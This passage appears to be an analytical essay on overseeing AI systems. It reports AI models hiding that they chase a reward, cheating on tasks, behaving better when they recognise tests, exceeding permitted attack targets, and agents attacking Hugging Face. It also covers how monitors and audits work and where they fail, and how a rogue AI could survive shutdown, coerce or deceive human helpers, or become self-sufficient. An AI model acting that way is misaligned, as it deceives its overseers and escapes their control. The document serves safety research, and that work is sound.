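Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate activations straight into English. Their method uses three copies of the model. One stays as it is and supplies an activation, *h*. Another, the verbalizer, writes a short description of *h*. The last, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild *h* from it. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt version, *ĥ*, as close as possible to the original. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

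FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation, and the double bars measure the distance between two lists of numbers. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 is perfect. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8. The formula doesn't measure whether the text is readable English, so the researchers first trained the verbalizer on ordinary summaries. In early experiments without that step, some verbalizers produced garbled text even as their scores rose.

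Getting from a description to a claim about what a model wants takes more steps, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues show with a small test of Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked for a random odd number, but the model's instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, whereas it always gave an odd number when the line was absent.

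1. The researchers read the descriptions at many points in the text and looked for themes that kept coming back. These suggested that the model had registered the reward for even numbers and suspected a test.
2. They formed a hypothesis, which was that this information was driving the choice of number.
3. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description and put both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two rebuilt activations gave them a direction leading from "rewarded" to "penalised".
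4. They added that direction to the model's activations at a single token and let it answer again. Odd numbers became much more common, and a random direction had a weaker effect.

The last step matters most because it shows that what the researchers had read in the model affected what it did. It does not establish a lasting motive. The behaviour was brittle, and a model that chases a reward in one artificial prompt may not do so anywhere else. To say that a model wants reward, researchers would need to find the same pattern in many situations, including some where this explanation and the other likely ones predict different actions.

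Other evidence can confirm a reading. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language, and the descriptions mentioned that language long before the model used it. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found prompts translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language.

Developers may not need a new translator for every version of a model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues found that they could reuse one on lightly retrained versions of the model it was built for (*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). The quality fell noticeably only for the largest model they tested.

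### Hidden aims that researchers planted

To test whether these methods can expose a hidden aim, researchers need a model whose aim they already know. Samuel Marks and colleagues built one in 2025 for "Auditing language models for hidden objectives". They trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, the automated systems that score a model's answers during training. Reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, for example, and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

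Teams of people who did not know the aim then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that success depended on access to the training data, where an investigator could find the fictional study. A real hidden aim might not have a document that explains it.

The researchers therefore repeated the game with an AI investigator and no training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the investigator found the aim in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts when it could read the English descriptions, and in less than 3 per cent with other tools. In a typical success, the investigator got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found a description that called this a known bias of reward models. Descriptions from a translator trained near the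 middle of the model's layers revealed the aim, but those from one trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned only individual biases.

A single model may be unusually easy or hard to investigate, so Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Each version had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour, they combined two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each examination, and one correct guess counted as a success.

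| What the investigator could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that wrote many varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that had the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that supplied the opening words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of the target's behaviour in ready-made tests | 30.9% |
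| A change to the target's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best methods did not look inside the model. Tools that did raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models. But on models with the stronger training against confessing, the investigator's success rate was 3 or 4 percentage points lower with these tools than with chat alone. Trying to make models more honest often led them to admit to faults they did not have, which wasted the investigator's time.

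Internal evidence was more useful when it gave the investigator topics to ask about. Some models argued against AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. In one group of runs, the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with a tool that describes activations in words, and 15 with the helper models that wrote texts or opening words.

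These planted habits may be easier to find than a real plot. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training may leave clearer traces than an aim that develops gradually over a model's whole training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise calls it unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours would help as much with natural ones.

### Readable but not understood

An English description of an activation can give the reconstructor enough information to pick out the right activation without explaining it, much as a library's shelf number is enough to find a book without revealing what the book argues. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as a sign that the training worked, not that the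 descriptions were good.

Descriptions can also contain false details. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) traces this to the reconstruction score, which does not penalise a false detail if the rebuilt activation comes out the same. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that longer training with the standard method made descriptions better at predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details. The paper proposes a different training method that keeps the improvement while limiting these details.

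Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim in a description is more reliable if it recurs at neighbouring tokens, and that a description's general themes are true more often than its details. For a text on Korean historical records, for instance, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Anyone can catch that error by reading the text, but when a description makes a claim about the model's aims, there is no text to check it against, so nobody knows how often those claims are wrong.

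Two leading research groups have lowered their ambitions accordingly. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had turned away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult. Translating activations into text is easier, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough as a primary line of defence.

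Lindsey sees urgency partly because people can learn less from models' written reasoning than they once could. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models write out less of their reasoning, investigators will depend more on tools that are still unreliable.

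Nobody seems to have used such tools on the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) found no mention of activations or interpretability in the reports by OpenAI and the independent investigators. Henry thinks this is partly because the tools are immature and struggle with large models working through long tasks. The episode is therefore little evidence of whether reading activations could have exposed the attack. It also shows a drawback of withdrawing a model completely, since the investigators could not run new tests on the one they most wanted to understand. A ruler who executes a plotter likewise can't question him again, but a developer could keep a withdrawn model's weights in secure storage for study.

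### Staged situations and models that recognise them

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a programming task that offered an obvious way to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a test of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 per cent of runs without the line and 53 per cent with it. For Claude Fable 5.2, the rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent. These results are tentative, since they come from a couple of days' work on a single task, but they suggest that the newer model behaves better when it knows it is being tested.

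Developers can also give successive models the same test. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should take the model's awareness of tests into account.

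AI models' awareness of being tested has been growing for some time. In October 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found signs that GPT-6 Astra recognised tests in 41.1 per cent of samples when it reasoned at length. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found more of these signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

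A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated activations at 50 random points in each of Opus 4.6's replies into written descriptions, and counted a reply as showing signs of recognition if any description referred to a test. They found such signs in 16 per cent of replies in a test of destructive coding, where the model never mentioned its suspicion, and on 26 per cent of problems in a popular coding benchmark. In real conversations with users, the figure was below 1 per cent. These percentages are more useful for comparing tests, and Anthropic does not treat them as the model's own estimate of the odds that it is in a test.

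Suppose a model takes a share *a* of staged situations for tests. It misbehaves at rate *t* in those and at rate *r* in the ones it takes for real. The rate that developers measure is then

*m* = *a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *r*

If the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, *t* is 0 and *r* is *m*/(1 − *a*). With a measured rate of 2 per cent, *r*, the rate in situations that seem real, would be about 3.4 per cent if the model recognised 41 per cent of the tests and 20 per cent if it recognised 90 per cent. If it recognised every test, the results could not be used to estimate *r*.

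Researchers have some ways to reduce the signs that a model recognizes a test. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite test questions to resemble ordinary requests, these signs fell or stayed the same in all eleven tests they tried. The signs also became rarer when they weakened the activations associated with being tested. No interrogator can do that to a suspect, though it may change the model's behavior in other ways.

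Developers need to vary their tests as well as repeat them. If a model always plots in one of 20 kinds of situation and never in the others, developers who pick one kind at random and run it 1,000 times have a 95 per cent chance of missing the plot, because every run tests the same kind of situation. If they instead run 60 tests, each using a kind chosen at random from the 20, the chance of missing it is 0.95^60, or about 5 per cent. Repetition helps measure rare or random responses within one situation, but it can't reveal what the model would do in a situation that nobody thought to test.

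### What an alarm is worth

Plotting is probably rare, and that makes alarms hard to interpret even if a monitor is good. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents a day and one of them is plotting. A monitor raises an alarm for 90 per cent of plotters and, by mistake, for 4 per cent of innocent agents. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an agent is plotting once the monitor has flagged it:

P(plot | alarm) = P(alarm | plot) × P(plot) / P(alarm)

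On average, the monitor flags 0.9 plotters and about 400 innocent agents a day, so about 0.2 per cent of the agents it flags are plotters (0.9/(0.9 + 400)). The table shows what happens if the monitor flags fewer innocent agents but is no better at catching plotters.

| Innocent agents flagged | False alarms a day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 400 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8% |
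| 0.01% | 1 | 47% |

No published work gives a false-alarm rate for detecting plotting. The 4 per cent figure comes from the closest available measurement, a search for signs that Opus 4.6 had recognised a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both turned out to be conversations about designing tests. With only 50 sessions, the true rate could easily be below 1 per cent or above 10. Similar mistakes are to be expected from a monitor for plotting, which might flag agents that are helping people write about AI takeovers.

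A second monitor helps a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it checks every flagged agent, and also catches 90 per cent of plotters but flags only 1 per cent of the innocent agents it checks, about four false alarms a day remain and the chance that an alarm is real rises to about 17 per cent. If the second monitor is a copy of the first and uses the same evidence, it will probably repeat the same mistakes, and the chance will barely change.

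Copies share a disposition, so investigators can also look for a rise in the total number of alarms. If 500 of the 10,000 agents were plotting instead of one, there would be about 830 alarms a day instead of about 400. The company could tell from the total that something was wrong before it knew which alarms were real. A plot involving only a few copies would barely change the total.

By the same rule, a search that finds nothing can bring little reassurance. Suppose investigators think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden aim. If their method finds such aims 58 per cent of the time, as the best one in AuditBench did, and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 4.5 per cent. If the method succeeds 15 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to 8.6 per cent.

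### Who does the reading

People can't read enough of this material themselves. The verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for each activation. At 300 tokens per activation, fully covering a million-token record would produce 300 million tokens. Anthropic considers that impractical and reads samples. But if the revealing passage takes up 1 per cent of a record, 50 random samples will miss it about 61 per cent of the time. In Anthropic's blackmail test, signs of recognition appeared less often in the samples than in the model's written reasoning.

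AI systems therefore do most of the reading, and people check some of it. Two researchers on the Anthropic study graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the AI grader on 97 per cent of them. AI investigators can still overlook evidence they already have. Some AuditBench models wrote programs that passed tests by storing the expected answers, and a sparse autoencoder picked up patterns related to programming competitions. The AI investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code but never worked out what the patterns meant.

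The model doing the reading may also be dishonest. In July, the investigators relied on a model whose copies had taken part in the attack. A verbalizer is even closer to its subject, since it starts as a copy of the model under suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that it may report honestly even if that model would not, because its training rewards descriptions from which the activation can be rebuilt. That hope is reasonable, but a description can include false additions and still earn the reward.

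An unrelated model could provide a partial check. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites work by Anurin showing that one model's reconstructor can use another model's descriptions, though with a substantial loss of accuracy. Developers can also test whether the reader finds known cases mixed in with the others, as AuditBench does with whole models. This measures how well a reader detects plots that people know how to build, so it does not resolve Finnveden's doubt about plots that people could not recognise even with the evidence before them. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood, and that some of the most useful techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

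## Dependence on hardware and power that people run

People who cannot tell what a model is planning may still be able to switch off the machines it runs on. When a data centre loses power, every copy of the model running there stops. The officers in Luttwak's account of coups also rely on machinery, including the state's vehicles and radios, and on its fuel, and losing any of these can ruin a coup. But when the power fails, the officers can still walk to the next barracks and try again.

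Cutting the power stops the AI system's copies, but they can start again later because their weights are still on disk. Cutting the power is therefore more like arresting human plotters than executing them. It gives people time to find and delete the weights, but if they restore the power too soon, the attempt may resume.

### What keeps a model running

The table lists what a large model needs and who supplies it. The last column gives rough times for a typical large data centre.

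| Need | Main suppliers | How long copies could run without it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to accelerators | Cloud companies and other owners | Seconds, once the owner ends the run |
| Electricity | Power stations and grid operators, with batteries and generators on site | Minutes on batteries, then perhaps a day or more on generators |
| Cooling | Data-centre staff, equipment makers and often water companies | Minutes, before the chips shut down to avoid overheating |
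| Links between servers | Network engineers and makers of cables and switches | Seconds if the model needs several servers, otherwise no fixed limit |
| Links to the outside world | Telephone and internet companies | No fixed limit, but the copies cannot reach anything outside |
| Repairs and spare parts | Technicians and manufacturers | Months to years, as servers fail |
| New accelerators | Designers such as Nvidia, and chip factories, mostly in Taiwan | Years, but with no new hardware to grow on |

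A data centre's owner can stop the copies of an AI system running there faster than anyone else can. An employee can end the runs with a command, or open the circuit breakers if the copies have taken over the software that ends runs. An outsider who cuts the data centre off from the grid may have to wait for its generators to run out of fuel.

The slower limits would matter if AI systems had already taken control of the machines and people refused to work for them.

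### How long a cluster would last without repairs

Failure records from AI companies allow a rough estimate of how fast the servers in a large cluster would fail if AI systems seized it and its technicians walked out.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 GPUs. With eight GPUs to a server, that is about 3.8 a day per 1,000 servers. Meta has since cut this rate to 2.3, in a later job on about 32,000 GPUs, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). Hardware faults caused 78 per cent of the interruptions in that job.

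Many interruptions leave the server in working order. *Leto* (2026) cites two studies of how often it was enough to restart training on the same hardware. A restart solved 22.7 per cent of failures at the Chinese company ByteDance and 73 per cent in a study of 256 GPUs. If each of the other failures put one server out of action for good, the share of servers still working after *t* days would be

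share = e^(−0.0023 × *r* × *t*)

where *r* is the fraction of failures that a restart does not solve. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a separate set of figures from IBM, whose hardware failed at a rate of 2 to 5 per cent a month and often needed repair by the manufacturer. The table treats all of those failures as permanent.

| Assumption | Working after one year | Working after five years | Half the servers gone after |
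|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's rate, every interruption permanent | 43% | 1.5% | 10 months |
| Meta's rate, ByteDance's share of restarts | 52% | 4% | 13 months |
| Meta's rate, the 256-GPU study's share of restarts | 80% | 32% | 37 months |
| IBM, 5% a month | 54% | 5% | 14 months |
| IBM, 2% a month | 78% | 30% | 34 months |

In both sets of figures, excluding the worst case in the first row, half the servers would be gone in roughly one to three years.

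The cluster might last longer than that. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes 17 failures over 55 days on 504 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs. Ten of them produced an error code, and the prescribed fix for each was a restart, a reset or a reboot, which software can do without anyone touching the machine. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators took a server out of use. In a cluster like that, losses would slow once the worst servers had failed.

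Some evidence also suggests that chips can run for many years. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* disputes a popular claim to the contrary from an anonymous Google architect. In the best-cooled part of the Titan supercomputer, more than 95 per cent of GPUs survived for three years. Microsoft tested servers without technicians by sealing 864 of them in a steel tube full of nitrogen, which it sank off Orkney in 2018 and left there for two years. Only a handful failed, at one-eighth of the rate on land. The team suspects that nitrogen helped because it is less corrosive than oxygen, and that the absence of people bumping into the equipment helped too.

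However, those servers used far less power than today's AI systems, and Titan had staff maintaining its power supply and cooling. In an abandoned data centre, one failed pump or transformer could stop hundreds of working servers. One to three years is a reasonable guess for how long a cluster would run if its power and cooling somehow kept working, but it could stop much sooner if they failed.

Training a new model is easier to disrupt than running copies of an old one, because the accelerators have to work in step and one fault can halt them all. *MCCL* (2026) gives an example in which each network link lasts five years on average. With 100,000 such links, the first failure would come after roughly 26 minutes.

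Salpekar and colleagues expected a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. Restarting took up to 10 minutes, which could leave only 44 per cent of the time for training. Their new method restarts only the affected group of GPUs and raises this to 80 per cent. A defender who could cause a few extra faults an hour might therefore ruin a large training run without shutting down the data centre. The same faults would have little effect on running copies of an AI, since each small group of accelerators works independently of the rest.

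### Reasons to act, and the price of acting

People could switch the copies off rather than wait for the hardware to decay. To do that, they would have to know there is a reason to act, agree to do it, and accept losing whatever else the machines were doing.

The first condition was not met in July 2026. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face stopped at the same time on 12 July, probably because something external ended their runs, but OpenAI did not yet know about the attack.

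Governments may also struggle to tell who is attacking them. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need in the exercise was to establish who was behind the attack before countries could respond together. A government that blamed foreign hackers would be more likely to retaliate against another state than to ask a cloud company to turn off its servers.

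Switching off a data centre is expensive, and harder to justify if most alarms are false. According to Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown*, a data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run, so an idle day wastes about $23 million, before counting what its customers lose. Suppose the owner shuts down for a day after every alarm. If only 0.2 per cent of alarms are real, as in the earlier example of a monitor that flags 4 per cent of innocent agents, the owner will spend about $11.6 billion for every real plot it interrupts, which no owner would accept. If 47 per cent are real, it will spend about $50 million, which might look cheap.

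Shutting down the machines that run an AI system also becomes more disruptive as other services come to depend on them. A company might accept a day without its coding assistants, but hospitals, banks and power companies that used the same models for essential work would object strongly to losing them without warning.

A plot spread over many owners puts people in a position like that of plotters who fear informers, because a single owner who fails to act can spoil the effort. If copies run on machines with 20 owners, and each owner independently has a 95 per cent chance of shutting them down in time, the chance that all of them do so is

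0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

or about 36 per cent. Nineteen shutdowns out of 20 would still achieve a lot, because they would reduce the number of copies and give people more time. However, the remaining copies could spread again.

Large groups of copies of a large model are easier to stop because few owners have the hardware to run them. Even a thousand copies of a model the size of Kimi K3 need hundreds of accelerators. It is harder to stop small models running on millions of household devices, or copies whose owner refuses to cooperate. For example, a government might not want to stop copies that were attacking its rival.

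### Shutting down networks across the world

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice against a rogue AI system. He assumes that the system has spread around the world or is about to, and that it threatens human well-being and the survival of the US government.

| Option | How it would work | Main obstacles |
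|---|---|---|
| Stop internet routing | The largest network operators withdraw the routes that carry traffic between networks | Most of these operators are probably outside the United States, and a capable system might find other routes |
| Stop domain names | The 12 organisations behind the internet's central address book shut it down | Saved copies would keep most look-ups working for about a day, and AI systems can use numerical addresses |
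| Disconnect cables and exchanges | Crews disable the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and important undersea cables | This would disrupt most traffic, but satellites, private lines and more than a thousand smaller exchanges would remain |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Nuclear explosions in space send out pulses that damage electronics on the ground | Buildings shield equipment, the power grid might suffer more than the computers, and other states might fire back |
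| Programs that fight the AI system | One kind uses up the computing power it needs, and another hunts it down and deletes it | Nobody has built them, and they might escape control themselves |

Nine of the 12 organisations in the second row are headquartered in the United States, and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer thinks this concentration makes domain names an easier target than routing. But domain names exist for people's convenience, so AI systems might do almost as well without them.

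Vermeer estimates that one explosion produces a strong electromagnetic pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 explosions. The explosions would look to other nuclear powers just like the start of a nuclear war.

Vermeer concludes that none of the options is reliable. Shutting down the internet could slow the copies' spread and make it harder for them to work together, but people would still have to hunt them down without the internet, while coping with the loss of many services that depend on it. He thinks programs that fight the AI system are somewhat more likely to work, though he calls them highly speculative. These programs could use whole data centres openly, while the rogue system might have to steal computing power from scattered machines.

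These findings are less discouraging for earlier stages. Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, because he wanted options with global reach. Where people can identify the right sites, he thinks cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better than a pulse. He also expects that planning with other countries beforehand would make more options available. His study is strong evidence against relying on a last-minute global switch, but it provides little evidence on whether people could stop a group that still runs on one company's accelerators.

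### Hired, deceived and coerced helpers

AI systems could depend less on most people by securing the help of a few. Cotra has proposed a milestone for the end of this process, a "self-sufficient AI population" that could maintain its hardware and keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. It would need to repair power stations, mine quartz, make chips and find new materials when old sources ran out. Yamakawa (2024) had already argued that the ability to survive in the physical world differs fundamentally from intelligence, so a model might surpass people at reasoning long before it could do without them.

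Cotra discussed the milestone with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, an interview for the magazine Asterisk. She guessed that tens of millions of people now keep the world's AI systems running. If AI systems killed everyone today, they would soon stop running.

But a seizure of power does not require killing anyone. Human dictators leave engineers in their jobs, and Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly keep firm control while depending on people for physical work. Some of those people might not know they were helping an AI system. A technician who replaces a faulty server usually follows a work order on a screen, and would have no particular reason to ask whether a person wrote it.

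Whether refusal could work depends heavily on how many people the AI systems need. If they need ten million workers, they have to secure the cooperation of whole industries, but Cotra worries that a small number of coerced people or willing defectors would be enough if they need only hundreds or thousands.

Lee agrees that the number could fall well before it reaches zero. He imagines workers with cameras and earpieces following instructions from a model that makes all the important decisions. This might be possible a decade or more before robots could replace the workers, though he hopes people would not put up with it.

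Lee doubts that a thousand such workers would be enough, even with millions of robots. The jobs that machines can't finish are scattered across the world. If a factory needs a mineral from Chile, someone has to be at the mine when the machinery breaks. He guesses that such an economy would still need tens of millions of people.

### Robots in place of workers

If robots did the remaining work, AI systems would not need to persuade or coerce anybody. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots the world makes now.

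| Type | Made in 2025 | Time for production to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The trend for humanoids is the least reliable. Production started from almost nothing, and most buyers want them for research or marketing because the robots can't yet do much useful work.

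Denain and Rivière also ask what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough for most manual jobs. A new factory would take six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West. The scarcest parts would be precision gears called reducers, which let a small motor move a heavy limb. Manufacturers worldwide make enough of one type of reducer for only about 500,000 humanoid robots a year.

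If demand jumped at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider five to ten million plausible if gear makers expand aggressively. They assume that ordinary human managers and workers run the factories, so production could grow faster if capable robots helped build more robots.

Durability matters as much as output. Once production is steady, the number of robots at work is

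working robots = robots made per year × working life in years

If factories built ten million robots a year and each lasted three years, the workforce would reach 30 million. If each lasted only a week, no more than about 190,000 would be working at any time. This is why Lee emphasizes repairs so strongly. A human body can work for decades, but a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week has to keep going back to the factory.

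Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their software than by their bodies. If so, better software could quickly make existing machines useful, and AI software has been improving fast. Lee thinks the bodies are also a serious problem. Human hands have many touch sensors and can hold something firmly without crushing it, which is difficult for robots.

His caution also comes from watching earlier robots spread slowly. Six years before the interview, he saw small delivery robots working well on the pavements of an American university and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has since grown, but the robots are still uncommon, probably because of repairs, the need for human helpers and thin profits.

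Lee and Cotra also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee suggests that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know things about handling particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra answers that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI systems on this work, since chip factories cannot keep up with demand. More capable systems might also learn by trial and error, as new employees do.

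Cotra wrote in January 2026 that a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. They differ partly because Cotra thinks very capable AI systems might bypass ordinary robots by inventing tiny machines that copy themselves, somewhat as bacteria do. Lee does not rule this out but thinks it might take decades.

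### An industry that builds itself

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes a progression from AI systems that direct human workers, to factories where robots do all the work, and eventually to very small machines that build things atom by atom. Growth speeds up because robots and factories can produce more robots and factories much faster than the human workforce can grow.

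Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* gives a later estimate of that pace. It uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to calculate how fast the whole economy could grow if it reinvested its output and labour cost nothing. It estimates that the economy would double about once a year, even under cautious assumptions and heavy regulation.

At that rate, an automated economy that began at 1 per cent of the size of today's industry would match it after about 6.6 years (log₂ 100), and one that began at 0.1 per cent would take about ten. An industry of that size would be hard to hide, and for most of that time people could still bomb it, blockade it or refuse to sell to it. The estimate assumes free labour, so it doesn't show whether Cotra or Lee is right about when robots will be able to replace workers.

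### How long the check lasts

This evidence suggests that AI systems' physical dependence on people is the strongest check early on and weakens with automation. A group of copies hidden inside one company today would run on that company's accelerators, so the company could end the attempt in minutes. If the copies later spread to hardware with many owners, people would need to coordinate to shut them down. If robots then took over the repairs, the power stations and the chip factories, people could no longer stop the machines by refusing to work, and might have to use force. People would probably also rely on AI systems for more of what they need, which would make them slower to switch anything off.

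Lee disputes how fast this will happen. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job and hire people for the rest, so humans and robots would depend on each other for a long time. If he is right, governments would have decades in which AI systems could not keep running if people collectively refused to work.

Cotra objects to treating dependence as protection in the first place. People may go on supplying a hidden group because they don't know it exists, and a group in open control might find workers who cooperate. Refusing would also hurt the workers, since the grid that powers a data centre often heats their homes. A strike by every engineer could shut down the machines, but an engineer who walked out alone would lose their job without stopping them. Like Singh's officers, each would therefore have to guess what the others would do.

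Small models on household devices are an exception to the whole pattern, because people already power and replace those devices for their own reasons.

Cotra wants researchers to map the industries behind AI and count how many people the current systems could not run without. Repeating the count every year would show how much this dependence still limited AI systems. She also suggests watching for signs that a model is trying to lower the number, since any system that attempted to take power would probably have to reduce its need for people.
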